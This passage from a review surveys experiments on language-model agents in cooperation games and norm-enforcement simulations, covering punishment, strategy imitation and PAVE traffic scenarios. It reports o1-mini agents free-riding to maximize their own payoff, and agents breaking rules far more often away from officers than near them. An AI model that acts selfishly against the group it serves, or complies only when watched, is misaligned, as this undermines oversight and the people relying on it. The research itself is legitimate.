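| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
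| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All contributed less on average than the four standard models, but their behavior varied. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning institution and never free-rode, but its contributions stayed around 11 tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run, and the others from five.

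Punishment does not seem to explain why the standard models cooperated. In the human experiment on which the researchers based their game, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every language model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Llama's contributions also barely changed when the researchers tripled the price of punishing or cut its effect to a third, so Llama may simply have been inclined to contribute.

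The researchers attribute free-riding to self-interested reasoning. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Self-interest explains o1-mini's contributions better than its choice of institution. Under the prompt for a reworded version of the game, only members of the sanctioning group would receive the extra 20 tokens, yet o1-mini joined that group just 28.6 per cent of the time. A purely selfish agent would have joined for the tokens unless it expected heavy punishment. In the main runs, o1-mini often wrote that it chose its institution to avoid risk or complexity.

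The experiment does not show what would have happened without a sanctioning institution, because every agent could always join one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares games with and without the option to punish, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four for ten rounds. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20, whereas among people it raises them by about 12 tokens.

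Misdirected punishment may be part of the reason. At three of the six model sizes, agents tended to punish those that contributed most. The largest model punished low contributors instead, but its contributions still fell by half a token. Teo's software also counted any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so some intended punishments may not have been applied.

### Assigning agents to punish

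Warnakulasuriya and colleagues did not leave the choice to the model. They assigned each agent a strategy based on Boyd and Richerson's model and tested which strategies spread. Eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, ate out in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperation, and ordering the expensive one, partly at the others' cost, as defection. The prompts assigned four strategies:

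- A *reluctant cooperator* defects until somebody punishes it, then always cooperates.
- An *easy-going cooperator* always cooperates and never punishes.
- A *punisher* cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A *moralist* also punishes agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, every agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and might copy that agent's strategy. The probability of switching was 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better the other agent had done. An agent that was 2 points behind would therefore switch with a probability of 88 per cent. The researchers ran one simulation of ten meals for each combination of starting population and penalty:

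| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Size of penalty not stated | Punishing costs 1, being punished costs 3 | Punishing costs 1, being punished costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators take over | Punishers and moralists share the population | Moralists take over |
| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Punishers and moralists share the population |

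When the prompt did not specify the costs, the model supplied its own and apparently set the penalty too low to make defection unprofitable. A team that writes "you may be penalised" into its norms without giving an amount could have the same problem.

The prompts told the language models when to punish, and a formula decided when they switched strategies, so the simulations do not show that the models would choose to punish. The simulations also do not test whether the metanorm is stable. Agents could copy only strategies that others still used, so no new defector could appear once the last reluctant cooperator had switched.

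### When enforcement ends

If sanctions work only while somebody is enforcing them, a team can never stop monitoring. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAVE* that earlier experiments did not examine whether compliance recovers after enforcement ends. Their own simulation covers traffic rules in a small town. PAVE is a decision procedure that lets an agent break a rule only for a good enough reason. The agent scores the reason from 1 to 100 according to whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the breach is as small as possible and whether a legal alternative exists. If the score is below a threshold that depends on the agent's personality, the agent must comply.

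Ten agents ran with each of four models, five times per scenario. With GPT-4o, the agents in a café broke no traffic rules until a fire started. They then broke the rules that blocked their escape 81 per cent of the time, but unrelated rules only 2 per cent of the time. They were complying again about four time steps after leaving the danger area.

In a second scenario, traffic officers stood at two of the intersections and told people to hold back. Agents obeyed them 94 per cent of the time, even when their own scores would have justified leaving. Agents broke the rules 5 per cent of the time within three tiles of an officer, but 65 per cent of the time more than 12 tiles away. The next day, with the fire out, the four models broke the rules 4 to 9 per cent of the time, about the same as after the fire in the scenario without officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' influence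 did not last, although elsewhere in the paper they describe it as persisting after enforcement ends.

Neither statement has much support. The fire was out by the second day, so agents had little reason to break the rules whether or not they remembered the officers. PAVE requires agents to comply whenever the reason for a breach is too weak, so the return to normal was built into them. The officers gave instructions but never imposed a penalty.

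A third scenario comes closer to a proper test because the temptation stayed the same. Scripted pedestrians jaywalked in front of two commuters who were late for a meeting. GPT-4o agents without PAVE followed them 58 per cent of the time on the first day, when no officer was present, and 42 per cent on the second, when an officer stood nearby. With PAVE, the rates were 4 and 2 per cent. Having the officer there only on the first day would have tested whether agents kept complying after enforcement ended.

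### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Models | Sanctions | Runs | Result with sanctions compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 15, up to GPT-4o | None, only talk | 15 per model | Not tested |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 4 standard models and 3 reasoning models, one at three settings | Rewards and punishments that agents pay for | 5 per model, but 1 for two of them | Not tested |
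| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Assigned punishers and moralists | 1 per condition | Not tested, only the size of the penalty |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5 in six sizes | Punishments that agents pay for | 24 groups per condition | Slightly lower contributions |
| Rehm | 8, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Laws that agents write and vote on | 40 per condition | Higher survival when fish were plentiful, but possibly by chance |
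| Yehia and colleagues | 4, including GPT-4o | Officers' instructions without penalties | 5 per model and scenario | Fewer breaches near officers |

None of these experiments shows that language-model agents sustain cooperation by paying to punish one another. The evidence is better for penalties that cost the other agents nothing, such as the automatic fines that reduced collusion in the market experiment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues review a similar result from a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions. They also mention an exception, a donation game in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model keep cooperating. Agents also have more reason to punish when they benefit directly, as in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing environment, where companies gained by reporting rivals that overfished.

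The prompts may explain some of the differences between these results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so each model had to supply its own, whereas the firms in the market experiment were told to maximise profit. When the researchers described the public goods game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent, though in only one run. Rehm found a much larger effect. When fish were scarce, agents voted for their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time with no extra instruction, 91 per cent with an added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with one about self-interest.

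The finding that reasoning makes models less cooperative may also depend on which models were tested. All the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, and they differed from the standard models in more than their reasoning. Rehm switched extended reasoning on in the same eight models, and the success rate with scarce fish rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Both results may be right. An agent in Rehm's game starves if the lake collapses, so careful reasoning would favour saving the lake, while a free-rider in the public goods game loses nothing by its choice in that round, so careful reasoning would favour keeping the tokens.

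Developers have since replaced most of these models. Newer ones are less likely to make the arithmetic mistakes that emptied the lake in 2024, but better arithmetic would not stop an agent from free-riding when doing so earns it more. Repeating the public goods game with current models would help settle the question and need not be expensive, since most of the original runs cost less than $10 each. To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to run each model with and without extended reasoning, and with and without the sanctioning institution.
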